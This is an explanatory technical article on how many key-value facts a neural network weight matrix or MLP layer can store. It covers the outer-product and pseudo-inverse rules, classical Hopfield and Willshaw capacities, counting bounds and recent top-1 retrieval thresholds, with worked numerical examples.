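# How many facts a neural network layer can store and look up

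## What does it mean for a layer to store a fact, and how is its capacity counted?

A language model can complete "The capital of France is" without consulting a database because the information it needs is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A grid of numbers can work as a lookup table. In 1972, Teuvo Kohonen and several others described matrices that return a stored pattern when multiplied by a cue. Such a matrix is called an associative memory. It holds pairs of a key (the cue) and a value (the thing to return). Each pair is called an association or, in language models, a fact. For example, one fact pairs the key (France, capital) with the value Paris. All the pairs share the same numbers, so adding more of them eventually makes the answers unreliable. The memory's capacity is the number of pairs it can hold before that happens.

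### From words to vectors and back

Neural networks operate on vectors, so they represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of d numbers called an embedding. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists d = 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 8,192 for the largest Llama 2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

The simplest memory is a single d × d matrix W. Multiplying the key's embedding e by W gives a new vector of d numbers. To read an answer off that vector, one takes its dot product with the embedding u of each candidate answer (multiply entry by entry, then add up). The result is the candidate's score:

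score(Paris) = u(Paris) · W e(France, capital)

The candidate with the highest score is the answer. Every fact uses all d² entries of W, so each query also picks up small contributions, called crosstalk, from all the other stored facts.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between positions in the text, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, gave a minimal model of how the two layers could recall a fact together. Attention picks out the tokens for "France" and "capital" from the surrounding words and adds their embeddings. The MLP layer takes this sum as its key and maps it to a vector on which Paris scores highest. The paper also shows that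 the attention matrices could store the facts instead. The architecture therefore doesn't require facts to be in the MLP, and evidence that the MLP is the main store has to come from experiments on trained models.

An MLP layer multiplies its input by an m × d matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the m results (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. The hidden width m is commonly 4d, and the two matrices have 2md parameters in total. Many recent models use a gated MLP, which computes two hidden vectors from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry before applying the last matrix. This form has 3md parameters. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies gated MLPs.

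### What counts as getting the answer back

The strictest requirement is that W times the key exactly equal the embedding of Paris. A single matrix can then store only about d unrelated facts, because each row of W has d free entries and must satisfy one equation per fact. With more than d equations, there is generally no solution. The Hopfield network, the best-known classical associative memory, must similarly restore whole patterns, and it can store about 0.14d of them. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) contrast this result with their own setting in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*.

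A language model's task is easier because it only has to pick a token from a fixed vocabulary. The output vector can point only weakly towards Paris, as long as it points even less towards Lyon, Rome and every other candidate. This criterion, called top-1 retrieval, requires the correct answer to score higher than every other candidate for every stored key. Nichani and colleagues attribute the increase in capacity from the order of d to the order of d² to choosing from a fixed list instead of matching a vector. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) later proved where the limit lies for random embeddings with N keys and N possible answers, in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. A matrix that retrieves every answer exists when d² is above 2N log N (natural logarithm), but not when it is below.

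Sometimes a layer only needs to put the correct answer on a short list, because later layers can still sort the candidates. Barnfield and colleagues analysed this case. They require the correct answer to outscore the average of its strongest competitors (the top 1%, say), which guarantees it a place among that top 1%. Capacity is then a constant multiple of d², with no logarithmic factor, provided that retrieval may fail for a vanishing share of the keys.

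For a matrix with d = 1,000, and so a million parameters, the formulas give:

| What the matrix must deliver | Limit on N | N at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The value vector itself | d | 1,000 |
| The correct answer in first place | N log N = d²/2 | about 46,500 |
| The correct answer in the top 1% | 0.12 d² | about 123,000 |
| The correct answer in the top 10% | 0.25 d² | about 246,000 |

These limits are exact only as d grows without bound, and at the sizes people have simulated, trained matrices do somewhat better on top-1 retrieval. The "short" list can also still be long, since one percent of 123,000 answers is more than 1,200 candidates.

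Top-1 retrieval counts a fact as stored if the correct answer scores higher than every other answer, by any amount. The gap between its score and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer is called the margin. A small margin may not be enough inside a transformer, because the key that attention passes to the MLP contains some noise. Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing MLPs into a transformer and found that end-to-end accuracy lagged until the margin was well above zero. One MLP with perfect accuracy on its own reached only about 90% inside the transformer. Experimenters also have to choose an accuracy threshold. Nichani and colleagues count a set of facts as stored at 99% accuracy, which is a slightly more lenient standard than the theorems use.

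### Room for more vectors than dimensions

Ideally, all keys would be perpendicular to one another, because their dot products would then be zero and no fact would disturb another. But in d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular. A matrix of width 1,000 can tell 46,500 keys apart because high-dimensional space has room for many more directions that are nearly perpendicular.

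The count changes if the vectors only have to be nearly orthogonal. Luisto calls two vectors ε-almost orthogonal if their cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) lies between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, the angle between them can be anywhere from about 84 to 96 degrees.

So many such vectors fit because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. Their dot product is a sum of d terms, each about 1/d in size and as often negative as positive, so the terms mostly cancel. The sum is typically around 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. Larger values are exponentially rare, since the chance that the dot product lies outside the range from −ε to ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). K random vectors form fewer than K²/2 pairs, so as long as K stays below exp(dε²/4), the chance that at least one pair falls outside this range is less than one.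 A set of K vectors with every pair inside the range must therefore exist. For GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions and ε = 0.1, this guarantees about 20 trillion almost perpendicular directions.

The exponential formula gives a weak guarantee in lower dimensions, though. At d = 768 and the same ε, it guarantees only six vectors, fewer than the 768 exactly perpendicular ones that fit in that space. Loosening ε to 0.2 raises the guarantee to about 2,000. Luisto notes that the standard theorems give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions, and uses simulation for that range.

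These numbers also don't measure memory capacity. A query to W overlaps with all the stored keys at once, and many tiny overlaps can add up to a wrong answer. That is why 20 trillion directions can fit into a space whose d × d matrix holds only a few million facts by the top-1 formula.

Real token embeddings point in more similar directions than random vectors do. Luisto measured an average cosine similarity of 0.27 between the token embeddings of the smallest GPT-2, and 0.44 for one version of BERT, an older text-encoding model. Random vectors would average zero. The effect on storage depends on the memory. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that if the embeddings form a random cloud stretched in some directions, the best matrix can undo the stretching, so the top-1 limit stays the same. In the MLPs that Garcia and colleagues construct, however, clustered keys and values shrink the guaranteed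 margin.

This use of overlapping directions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines it as having more features than dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. In the paper's introductory example, a network had to pass five features through two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were active at once, but stored additional ones at oblique angles when features were rarely active. Fact lookup is a favourable case for superposition because a query normally presents one key at a time.

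The same word applies to the facts inside a weight matrix, where N pairs, with N far above d, overlap in the same d² entries. The extra capacity comes from this overlap. Nichani and colleagues note that with exactly perpendicular embeddings, the best possible matrix stores only d facts.

### The counting bound

There is also a limit that has nothing to do with geometry. Suppose there are N keys and each can have any of M possible answers. Then there are M^N different sets of facts that somebody might want to store. A network with P parameters, each recorded with b bits, has at most 2^(bP) distinct settings, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. A design that can store whichever set comes along needs at least as many settings as there are sets, so

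bP ≥ N log2 M.

Garcia and colleagues prove the bound in this form. Their proof doesn't depend on attention, gating or depth, so any architecture with a constant number of bits per parameter needs at least on the order of N log M parameters. Nichani and colleagues prove a version for facts drawn at random, which also covers memories too small to store every fact. With B bits in total, the expected loss is at least that of a memory that stores the B / log2 M most frequently queried facts perfectly and has no information about the others.

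If one million people each live in one of 1,000 cities, specifying one person's city takes log2 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, and specifying everyone's takes about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Experimenters have measured a rate of roughly 2 bits per parameter in trained language models. At that rate, storing all one million facts would take about 5 million parameters.

This argument assumes that people are assigned to cities arbitrarily. If half of them lived in one city and the rest were spread evenly over the other 999, a good code would need about 6 bits per person. If surnames gave away the city, it would need fewer still. The bound also assumes that the lists of people and cities are already known. Learning which tokens are possible answers requires extra bits, and Nichani and colleagues include a term for this in their bound for factual recall. Here, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that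 term is at most about 6,000 bits, which is negligible beside 10 million.

The other condition is that each parameter has a constant number of bits. Known constructions memorize N labels with only about √N parameters, but each parameter then needs about √N bits of precision, so the total is still about N bits.

### Facts, bits and parameters

Capacity can be reported in facts, bits or parameters, so claims about it are easy to misread. The number of facts means little without the number of possible answers to each. At 2 bits per parameter, a network of 5 million parameters can store 10 million bits, enough for one million of the city facts above or ten million yes-or-no facts.

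"Bits per parameter" can mean two things. One is the precision of each stored number, the b in the bound, which is often 16. The other is the amount of information about the facts that can be recovered from the model, divided by its number of parameters. Trained models reach about 2 bits per parameter in this second sense, and at that rate the million people need about 5 million parameters. The counting bound alone requires only about 620,000, which would be enough if all 16 bits of every parameter could store facts.

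The three numbers can differ widely. The d = 1,000 matrix from the table has one million parameters and holds about 46,500 facts under top-1 retrieval. With 46,500 possible answers, each fact carries about 15.5 bits, for a total of roughly 0.7 million bits. The matrix therefore stores about one fact per 21 parameters, or about 0.7 bits per parameter.

The parameter count also depends on whether the embeddings are included. The embeddings of those 46,500 keys and 46,500 answers take up 93 million numbers, far more than W itself, and the theory leaves them out. Nichani and colleagues justify this by treating the embeddings as shared parts of the larger network, fixed independently of the facts. Embeddings chosen that way carry no information about who lives where, so it is fair to leave them out of the memory's parameter count. In a real language model, training also shapes the embeddings,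 and some of the facts may end up stored there. In a BERT-type model with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens and d = 768, the embedding table has 23 to 38 million parameters. For the same recovered facts, leaving the table out of the parameter count gives a higher rate per parameter than including it, and the difference can be large in small models.

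## Why does adding associations to a matrix corrupt the ones already there?

The simplest way to fill the matrix W requires no training. For each fact, one multiplies every entry of the value vector u by every entry of the key vector e. The resulting d × d grid of products is the outer product ueᵀ, and the memory is the sum of these grids over all N facts:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Kohonen defined this sum in 1972 as the correlation matrix memory. Barnfield and colleagues trace closely related models to papers that James Anderson and Shun-ichi Amari published that year. It is also called the Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, because a weight grows when the two units it connects are active together.

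Storing a fact adds one grid of numbers to the matrix, and deleting the fact subtracts the same grid. Neither step requires looking at the other facts, which is convenient but means that nothing compensates when a new key resembles an old one.

### Three capitals in a 2 × 2 matrix

In an example with d = 2 and every vector of length 1, the key for France is (1, 0) and the key for Italy is (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. The value for Paris is (1, 0) and the value for Rome is (0, 1). Adding the two outer products gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

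Multiplying this matrix by the key for France gives (1, 0.6), which is the vector for Paris plus 0.6 times the vector for Rome. The output vector is wrong, but Paris still scores higher than Rome, 1 to 0.6. The key for Italy gives (0.6, 1), so Rome scores higher by the same amount.

Now add Spain, with key (0.8, 0.6), and Madrid, with value (−0.6, 0.8). The rows of the matrix become (0.52, −0.36) and (1.24, 1.28), and the scores are:

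| Query | Paris | Rome | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.52 | 1.24 | 0.68 |
| Italy | 0.02 | 1.77 | 1.40 |
| Spain | 0.20 | 1.76 | 1.29 |

All three queries now return Rome. The grid for France is still in the sum, unchanged, but the keys for France and Spain have a dot product of 0.8, so a query about France also retrieves Madrid's vector scaled by 0.8. That vector points partly away from Paris and mostly towards Rome, so it lowers the score of Paris and raises that of Rome. One fact disturbs another candidate's score only when its key overlaps with the query and its value overlaps with that candidate.

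### How large the crosstalk gets

For any number of facts, a query with the key e₁ gives

We₁ = u₁(e₁ · e₁) + u₂(e₂ · e₁) + … + u_N(e_N · e₁)

The keys have length 1, so the first term is exactly the stored value u₁. The other terms, called crosstalk, add every other value, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the query.

Suppose the keys and values are independent random vectors of length 1. Two such vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so the crosstalk is a sum of N − 1 vectors of about that length, pointing in unrelated directions. Because the directions are unrelated, the squared length of the sum is about the sum of the squared lengths, or N/d. The crosstalk therefore has length of about √(N/d), and at N = d it is about as long as the stored value.

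A candidate's score depends only on the part of the crosstalk that points along that candidate's vector. Each stored fact i contributes (eᵢ · e₁)(uᵢ · uⱼ) to the score of candidate j. This is a product of two small overlaps, so its size is about 1/d. The contributions are as often negative as positive, so N of them add up to about √N/d. That is smaller than the length of the whole crosstalk vector by a factor of √d, because the crosstalk is spread over d directions and the score measures only one.

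Two of the contributions are individually larger than the rest. One comes from any similarity between the queried value and the wrong candidate, and the other from any similarity between the wrong candidate's key and the query. Each adds about 1/√d, which is negligible compared with the rest combined once N is far above d.

The correct answer scores about 1, with the same noise of √N/d around it. Any single wrong candidate would come close to that score only as N approached d². But there are N − 1 wrong candidates, and the largest of N roughly Gaussian numbers is about √(2 log N) times their typical size. The correct answer to a typical query therefore scores highest as long as √(2N log N)/d is below 1, or N log N is below d²/2. Top-1 retrieval still works far beyond the point where the output vector has become mostly noise.

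The table gives estimates for d = 1,000. The last column treats the scores as independent Gaussians and includes the two larger contributions.

| N | Length of crosstalk (stored value = 1) | Crosstalk in one score | Queries answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 | practically all |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.10 | practically all |
| 20,000 | 4.5 | 0.14 | over 99% |
| 46,500 | 6.8 | 0.22 | about 60% |
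| 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.32 | about 10% |

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures the first kind of noise. It finds a noise-to-signal ratio of N/d in squared length and concludes that reliable recall needs d to be at least on the order of N. This is true for recovering the vector itself, but top-1 retrieval works with a much smaller d, as the row for 10,000 facts shows.

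Getting every query right is harder than getting a typical one right. For each of the roughly N² pairs of a query and a wrong candidate, the wrong candidate scores higher than the right one with probability about exp(−d²/4N), because the gap between two noisy scores has twice the variance of either. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the outer-product rule retrieves every fact when d² is above 8N log N. At d = 1,000, that allows about 13,200 facts, compared with 46,500 for the best possible matrix.

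According to Giorlandino and colleagues, the outer-product rule produces correct scores that are high on average but vary widely, so some facts have far more margin than they need while others score below their competitors. The best matrix instead raises the correct scores to just above the level the strongest competitor reaches.

### What the older capacity figures count

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, proposed memories built from on/off switches. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, fully analyzes one of them, the Associative Net. It is a grid of *d* key lines crossing *d* value lines, with a switch at each crossing. Each key or value is a pattern in which *a* of the *d* lines are active. Storing a pair turns on the *a*² switches where an active key line crosses an active value line, and a switch that is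 on stays on.

To recall a value, one activates the key's a lines, and a value line fires if all a switches it shares with them are on. The correct lines always fire, so the only errors are extra lines. If a fraction p of all switches is on, a wrong line fires with probability about p^a. Willshaw allows one extra line per recalled value, which means d p^a = 1.

Each stored pair covers a fraction a²/d² of the grid, so after N pairs the fraction of switches that are on is p = 1 − exp(−Na²/d²). The information stored per switch is log p · log(1 − p) in natural units. It is greatest when half the switches are on, at ln 2 bits, or about 0.69. The best number of active lines is log2 d, and the grid then holds 0.69 (d/log2 d)² pairs.

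A net with 1,024 input lines and 1,024 output lines would use 10 active lines per pattern and store about 7,270 pairs. But 0.69 is a limit for very large nets. At this size, Willshaw's more exact calculation, which subtracts the information needed to identify the extra line, gives about three quarters of that limit.

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used the outer-product rule for a different task, recovering a stored pattern from a partial or damaged version. Each pattern is a setting of d on/off neurons and serves as both key and value. The weights connect the neurons to one another. The network starts from the partial or damaged pattern and updates its neurons one at a time in random order. Each neuron switches on if its total weighted input is positive and off if it is negative. With symmetric weights, every change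 lowers a quantity called the energy, so the network eventually settles into a stable state.

Given a blend of 60% of one key and 40% of another, a linear memory, which performs a single multiplication, returns the same blend of their values. Hopfield expected the feedback in his network to make it settle, with high probability, on only the memory with the 60% share.

The signal-to-noise argument applies to each neuron in Hopfield's version, where the pattern being recalled contributes an input of d/2 and the other patterns contribute noise of about √((N − 1)d/2). For 100 neurons and 10 patterns, this gives a signal of 50 and noise of about 21, so each neuron has a 0.9% chance of error. The theory predicts that about 40% of the patterns are recalled without error, and in simulation 60% were. With 15 patterns, about half the starting patterns settled into states with fewer than 5 errors, and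 the rest drifted to quite different states. From these results, Hopfield estimated the limit at about 0.15d patterns.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated a limit of about 0.14d patterns for large networks. Below this limit, the network reaches states that nearly match the stored patterns, so the figure allows a few wrong neurons. They also found that the stored patterns correspond to the lowest-energy states only below 0.05d. Between 0.05d and 0.14d, the patterns remain stable, but other states have lower energy.

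The matrix can store fewer patterns if recall must be exact. In the usual version of the model, where neurons take the values +1 and −1, a neuron receives the wrong input with a probability of about exp(−d/2N). A typical pattern is recalled without error if d times this probability is small, which holds for N below d/(2 log d). For all the patterns to be recalled without error, Nd times the probability must be small, which lowers the limit to about d/(4 log d). Robert McEliece and colleagues proved both limits in 1987.

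With d = 1,000, these formulas give:

| Memory | What counts as recall | Number stored |
|---|---|---|
| Willshaw's switches | the value pattern with about one extra line | 7,000 pairs |
| Hopfield network | almost the whole pattern | 140 patterns |
| Hopfield network | most patterns exactly | 72 patterns |
| Hopfield network | every pattern exactly | 36 patterns |

The Hopfield figures look small partly because recovering a single pattern means setting 1,000 separate yes-or-no values correctly.

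When an overloaded network has feedback, a wrong neuron sends wrong input to all the others, and the errors can multiply until the state no longer resembles any stored pattern. Hopfield warned that adding memories beyond the capacity makes all of them irretrievable. A matrix used only once per query has no feedback, and at d = 1,000 the estimates above fall gradually.

Hopfield suggested keeping a network usable indefinitely by restricting each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3 and ignoring any change that would take it outside that range. New memories then overwrite old ones, and only the recent ones stay stable. He also tried keeping only the sign of each weight. At a fixed error rate, this reduces the number of memories to 2/π, or about 64%, of the original number. The network keeps most of its capacity, which suggests that the outer-product rule makes little use of the precision of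 its weights.

### Sparse codes and less similar keys

One classical remedy is to choose codes that overlap less. Two random patterns with 10 of 1,024 lines active share only about 0.1 lines on average, which is why Willshaw's net can store thousands of pairs using simple on-off switches. However, each pattern carries less information. There are about 2^78 ways to choose 10 lines out of 1,024, so a pattern holds about 78 bits, whereas an unrestricted pattern on the same lines could hold 1,024 bits.

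Something must also convert the raw data into sparse patterns, and the number of active lines should be the same each time. If it varies at random, Willshaw's limit falls from 0.69 to about 0.53 bits per switch. The net also needs accurate cues to work at full load. For a net with a million lines each way, he calculated:

| Cue | Pairs stored | Bits per switch |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 billion | 0.55 |
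| 10% of the correct lines missing, 10% of the active lines wrong | 1.2 billion | 0.32 |
| Half the correct lines missing, half the active lines wrong | 120 million | 0.06 |

Another remedy is to make the keys exactly perpendicular before storing anything. In the example with the capitals, subtracting 0.6 times the key for France from the key for Italy leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). This removes the crosstalk between the two facts. But every later query needs the same conversion, and at most d keys can be perpendicular to one another. The conversion also removes any similarity between the original keys, which may have been useful for recognising a variant of a known key.

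### Choosing better weights

The pseudo-inverse rule keeps the original keys for queries and changes what goes into the matrix. It pairs each value with a vector that has a dot product of 1 with its own key and 0 with every other key. For France this vector is (1, −0.75), and for Italy it is (0, 1.25). The resulting matrix has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and it returns Paris and Rome exactly. If E is the matrix whose columns are the keys and U the matrix whose columns are the values, the rule is

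W = U(EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ

The matrix EᵀE lists the overlaps between all pairs of keys, and multiplying by its inverse cancels them. Léon Personnaz, Isabelle Guyon and Gérard Dreyfus applied the rule to Hopfield networks in 1985. The rule works for up to d keys if no key is a linear combination of the others.

Unlike in the outer-product rule, adding a fact generally changes the vectors paired with all the old facts, so one can't just add a new grid and leave the others unchanged. Recall also becomes more sensitive to query errors as N approaches d. For random keys, the squared length of the output error is on average about N/(d − N) times that of the query error. This ratio is 1 at N = d/2 and 9 at N = 0.9d. When N exceeds d, the closest equivalent is the matrix that minimises the total squared error. If N is far above d and the keys are random, this is nearly the outer-product matrix multiplied by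 a constant.

Exact recall also constrains the matrix more than top-1 retrieval requires. The pseudo-inverse matrix for France and Italy returns Rome instead of Madrid for Spain's key, and none of its four entries can change without making one of the two exact answers inexact. But a matrix with rows (−0.4, 0.05) and (−2, 2.75) ranks the correct capital first for all three countries. Its output for France is (−0.4, −2), which is very different from the vector for Paris, but Paris still has the highest score, at −0.4, with Madrid at −1.36 and Rome at −2.

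How much can the best weights gain in general? The classical answer concerns the perceptron, a single unit that adds up d weighted inputs and outputs the sign of the total. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that such a unit can typically learn random yes-or-no labels for up to 2d random patterns, or two patterns per weight. Elizabeth Gardner obtained the same number in 1988 by calculating how much of the space of possible weights satisfies all the constraints. Her method also covers the case in which every pattern must clear a margin κ, measured in units of the typical score of an unrelated pattern:

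N/d = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(κ) is the area under it to the left of κ. A margin of zero gives N = 2d, and a margin of 1 reduces this to 0.52d. Each neuron in a Hopfield network is a perceptron that receives input from the others, so well-chosen weights could make almost 2d random patterns stable, compared with 0.14d under the outer-product rule. However, storing close to 2d patterns leaves almost no margin, so even a small error in the cue could change the result.

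Barnfield and colleagues derive a limit for short lists that has the same form as Gardner's, with d² in place of d. The average score of the strongest competitors sets the margin. For the top 1%, that average is about 2.67, which gives the 0.12d² quoted earlier.

Top-1 retrieval doesn't reduce to Gardner's problem as directly. Each fact imposes N − 1 inequalities on the whole matrix, one per wrong answer, and all facts share the same list of possible answers. The constraints are therefore strongly correlated, whereas in Gardner's calculation each pattern has an independent label.

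## What is the largest number of associations that one matrix can hold?

Because of these correlations, the exact top-1 limit was not known until 2026. Theorists study the limit in a simplified setting with N keys and N possible answers, one for each key. All 2N vectors are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution and have length close to 1. W can be any d × d matrix, chosen with knowledge of all the facts. The limit is the largest N for which some W ranks the correct answer first for every key.

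Nichani and colleagues proved in 2024 that the number of associations N in an outer-product matrix can be of order d², up to powers of log N. Barnfield and colleagues report that the proof needed d² to exceed N by a factor of order (log N)⁴. For 46,500 facts that factor is about 13,000, so the theorem would require d to be about 25,000 even if the constant were 1. For the matrices that Nichani and colleagues trained, d² only had to grow in proportion to N log N.

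### Why each key has its own answer

If many keys share an answer, the capacity of a linear memory can drop back to order d. In the extreme case, every fact is yes-or-no, and W outputs "yes" for a key e when (u(yes) − u(no)) · We is positive. This is a weighted sum of the d entries of e, so the matrix acts as a single perceptron, and Cover's result limits it to about 2d random facts. At d = 1,000, a matrix with a million entries can therefore store about 2,000 one-bit facts. If the answers are the seven continents, the differences between the answer vectors span six directions, so only 6,000 combinations of the million entries affect which continent scores highest.

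By the counting bound, yes-or-no facts should need the least storage. A linear memory can't achieve this saving, because most of its entries don't affect the choice between yes and no.

The outer-product rule has a related problem when many inputs share an answer. Suppose n of the stored countries have the answer Europe. A query about an Asian country then adds n random overlaps, each about 1/√d in size, to Europe's score. They sum to about √(n/d), which becomes as large as the correct answer's score as n approaches d. Real facts vary widely in how many inputs share an answer, since each country has its own capital but millions of people share a nationality.

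### The exact threshold

For one-to-one facts, Barnfield and colleagues prove the limit quoted earlier, d² = 2N log N. As the memory grows, the probability that some matrix retrieves every fact approaches 1 if the ratio d²/(N log N) stays above 2, and 0 if it stays below.

For a typical query to an outer-product memory, the crosstalk estimate gave the same constant, 2, by setting the strongest wrong score, √(2 log N) times √N/d, equal to 1. But the correct score also varies by about √N/d from one fact to another. In the worst cases, which fail first, the correct score drops by √(2 log N) times √N/d and a wrong score rises by the same amount. Together, these two shifts are twice as large as the single shift in the typical case, so d² must be four times as large, which gives the constant 8 quoted earlier for the outer-product rule. Barnfield and colleagues state that the rule can't do better.

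Between 2 and 8, then, the outer-product matrix fails on only a small share of the facts. Barnfield and colleagues reach the constant 2 by repairing those:

1. Split the coordinates of every vector into a large block and a small reserve.
2. Store all the facts in the large block with the outer-product rule.
3. Find the facts whose margin is negative or too small.
4. Store only these facts in the reserve, each with just enough weight to bring its margin up to a fixed positive level.

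The repair works because the reserved coordinates are independent of the large block and few facts have to share them. Crosstalk in the reserved coordinates is therefore too weak to cause errors in facts that were already correct.

This construction is useful for the proof but would be impractical for a real memory, because the reserve takes up a fraction (log N)^(−1/8) of the coordinates. That fraction goes to zero as N grows, but it is still 74% at N = 46,500 and drops below 10% only when log N exceeds 100 million.

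The other half of the theorem has to rule out every possible matrix. A small example shows how. Suppose the vector for Lyon lies exactly halfway between those for Paris and Nice. Then for any key and any W, Lyon's score is the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both.

Random vectors don't have exact midpoints like this, but a combination of many keys and answers can have the same effect. The requirement that fact i's answer outscore answer j says that W has a positive inner product with the matrix

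Aᵢⱼ = (uᵢ − uⱼ)eᵢᵀ

If positive multiples of these matrices add up to zero, no W can meet all the requirements, because a sum of positive numbers can't be zero.

Barnfield and colleagues first choose positive weights that make the sum nearly zero. This requires each key to have some wrong answers that lie about d/√N standard deviations out along a direction specific to that key. The furthest of N random answers lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations out, so suitable answers exist when d/√N is smaller than √(2 log N), which is again the condition d² < 2N log N. They then show that small changes to the weights can cancel the remainder without making any weight negative. So no storage rule can remove the logarithm if the correct answer must rank first for every fact.

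### Separate wrong answers for every key

Giorlandino and colleagues reached the same number for a modified problem. In their decoupled model, each key has its own independently drawn list of N candidates, so the wrong answers that compete with Paris are unrelated to those that compete with Rome.

When the facts are independent, a matrix chosen without looking at them gets each one right with probability 1/N, and all N right with probability N^(−N), or exp(−N log N). Adjusting the matrix's d² entries might overcome odds of about exp(−constant × d²), so the limit should lie where N log N is proportional to d². The constant can be found by calculating what fraction of all matrices get every fact right, using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually right but not rigorous. In this calculation, the matrices that get every fact right become more alike as N grows,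 and none are left at N log N = d²/2.

They later proved this limit for the decoupled model. Barnfield and colleagues proved the same limit for the original problem, so the two have the same capacity when W is unrestricted.

The decoupled model also covers matrices of limited rank. A matrix of rank m is the product of a d × m and an m × d matrix, like an MLP layer without its nonlinear step. Giorlandino and colleagues give limits on N log N/d² of 0.31 for m = d/4, 0.46 for m = d/2 and 0.50 for m = d, although their formula gives a value closer to 0.45 for m = d/2. Halving the rank from d to d/2 reduces the capacity by only about a tenth, because the directions that a random matrix stretches least contribute little.

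These limits are proved for the decoupled model. In the original problem, the proof shows that a matrix of rank m can store that many facts, but the claim that it can't store more is still a conjecture. The impossibility argument by Barnfield and colleagues doesn't account for rank, and the one by Giorlandino and colleagues relies on the separate lists. In simulations, the two problems gave indistinguishable accuracy curves at all three ranks, but the decoupled runs stopped at d = 150 because N separate lists of N candidates take too much memory.

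Both groups disclose that AI models helped with these proofs and say they checked the results themselves. ChatGPT helped Barnfield and colleagues sharpen their two bounds to the exact constant 2, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first version of the rank-limited proof.

### How the best matrix spends its weights

The scores explain how the best matrix gains a factor of four in N log N. Scores here are in units of the typical size of a wrong score. At d = 1,000 and 13,200 facts, the outer-product rule gives correct answers an average score of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 1. The strongest wrong answer typically scores only about 3.9. Nearly all the facts have a much larger margin than they need, because the average must be high enough for the facts with the smallest margins to be recalled too.

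When Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices at d = 150, the correct scores varied much less and lay just above the highest wrong scores. The wrong scores kept their bell-shaped distribution, so the trained matrix doesn't work by suppressing the wrong answers.

Ordinary training can find such a matrix. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent on a simple correlation loss produces the outer-product matrix. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is convex in W, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. Barnfield and colleagues show that if some matrix can retrieve every fact, then the matrix that minimizes this loss also does, provided the penalty on large weights is weak enough. Limiting the rank makes the problem non-convex, but the trained networks still came close to the predictions.

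### One thousand dimensions

For d = 1,000, the formulas give the following capacities. The last column is the information in the facts, N log2 N bits, divided by the number of stored weights. For a matrix of limited rank, the stored weights are the entries of its two factors.

| Memory | Facts | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Outer-product rule | 13,200 | 0.18 |
| Best matrix of rank 250 | 30,200 | 0.90 |
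| Best matrix of rank 500 | 42,000 | 0.64 |
| Best matrix of full rank | 46,500 | 0.72 |

The 0.72 bits per weight don't depend on d, since N log N = d²/2 gives N log2 N = 0.72d². The matrix of rank 250 stores fewer facts in total but about 25% more bits per weight, because its two factors have only half a million entries. According to the formula, the number of bits per weight rises towards 1.44 as the rank becomes a smaller fraction of d.

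All these values come from limits for infinitely large d, which are approached very slowly as d grows. The estimate √(2 log N) for the largest of N Gaussian numbers is too high at ordinary sizes. For N = 46,500, it gives 4.6, while the actual maximum is usually about 4.2. The largest competing score is therefore lower than the formula assumes, so a real matrix can hold more associations.

Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a corrected threshold of d² = N(2 log N − 3 log log N), plus smaller terms that they leave open. They derived it from a simpler model in which the N² combinations of keys and answers are independent. In their simulations, the fitted coefficient was −2.97 instead of −3. Ignoring the smaller terms, the correction changes the capacity as follows:

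| d | N from d² = 2N log N | N with the conjectured correction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 755 | 1,200 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 46,500 | 66,700 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 3.33 million | 4.46 million | 34% |

With 66,700 facts, the matrix stores about 1.07 bits per weight, well above 0.72. Giorlandino and colleagues measured the limit by searching for the largest N at which a trained matrix retrieved every fact correctly, for d between 24 and 512. Extrapolating from the larger sizes to infinite d gave N log N/d² = 0.50 ± 0.01, which agrees with the theorem. The theorem therefore seems to give the right limit for infinite d, but 46,500 is a conservative estimate for a layer of realistic size.

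### Settling for a short list

The short-list criterion introduced earlier, whose capacity has no logarithm, compares the correct answer's score with the average score of its k strongest competitors. Barnfield and colleagues call this average the Tail-Average Margin (TAM). Requiring the answer to outscore only the k-th strongest competitor would be more direct, but that condition isn't convex, so it is hard to optimise or analyse.

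For a list containing a fixed fraction r of all the answers, the TAM of Gaussian scores is

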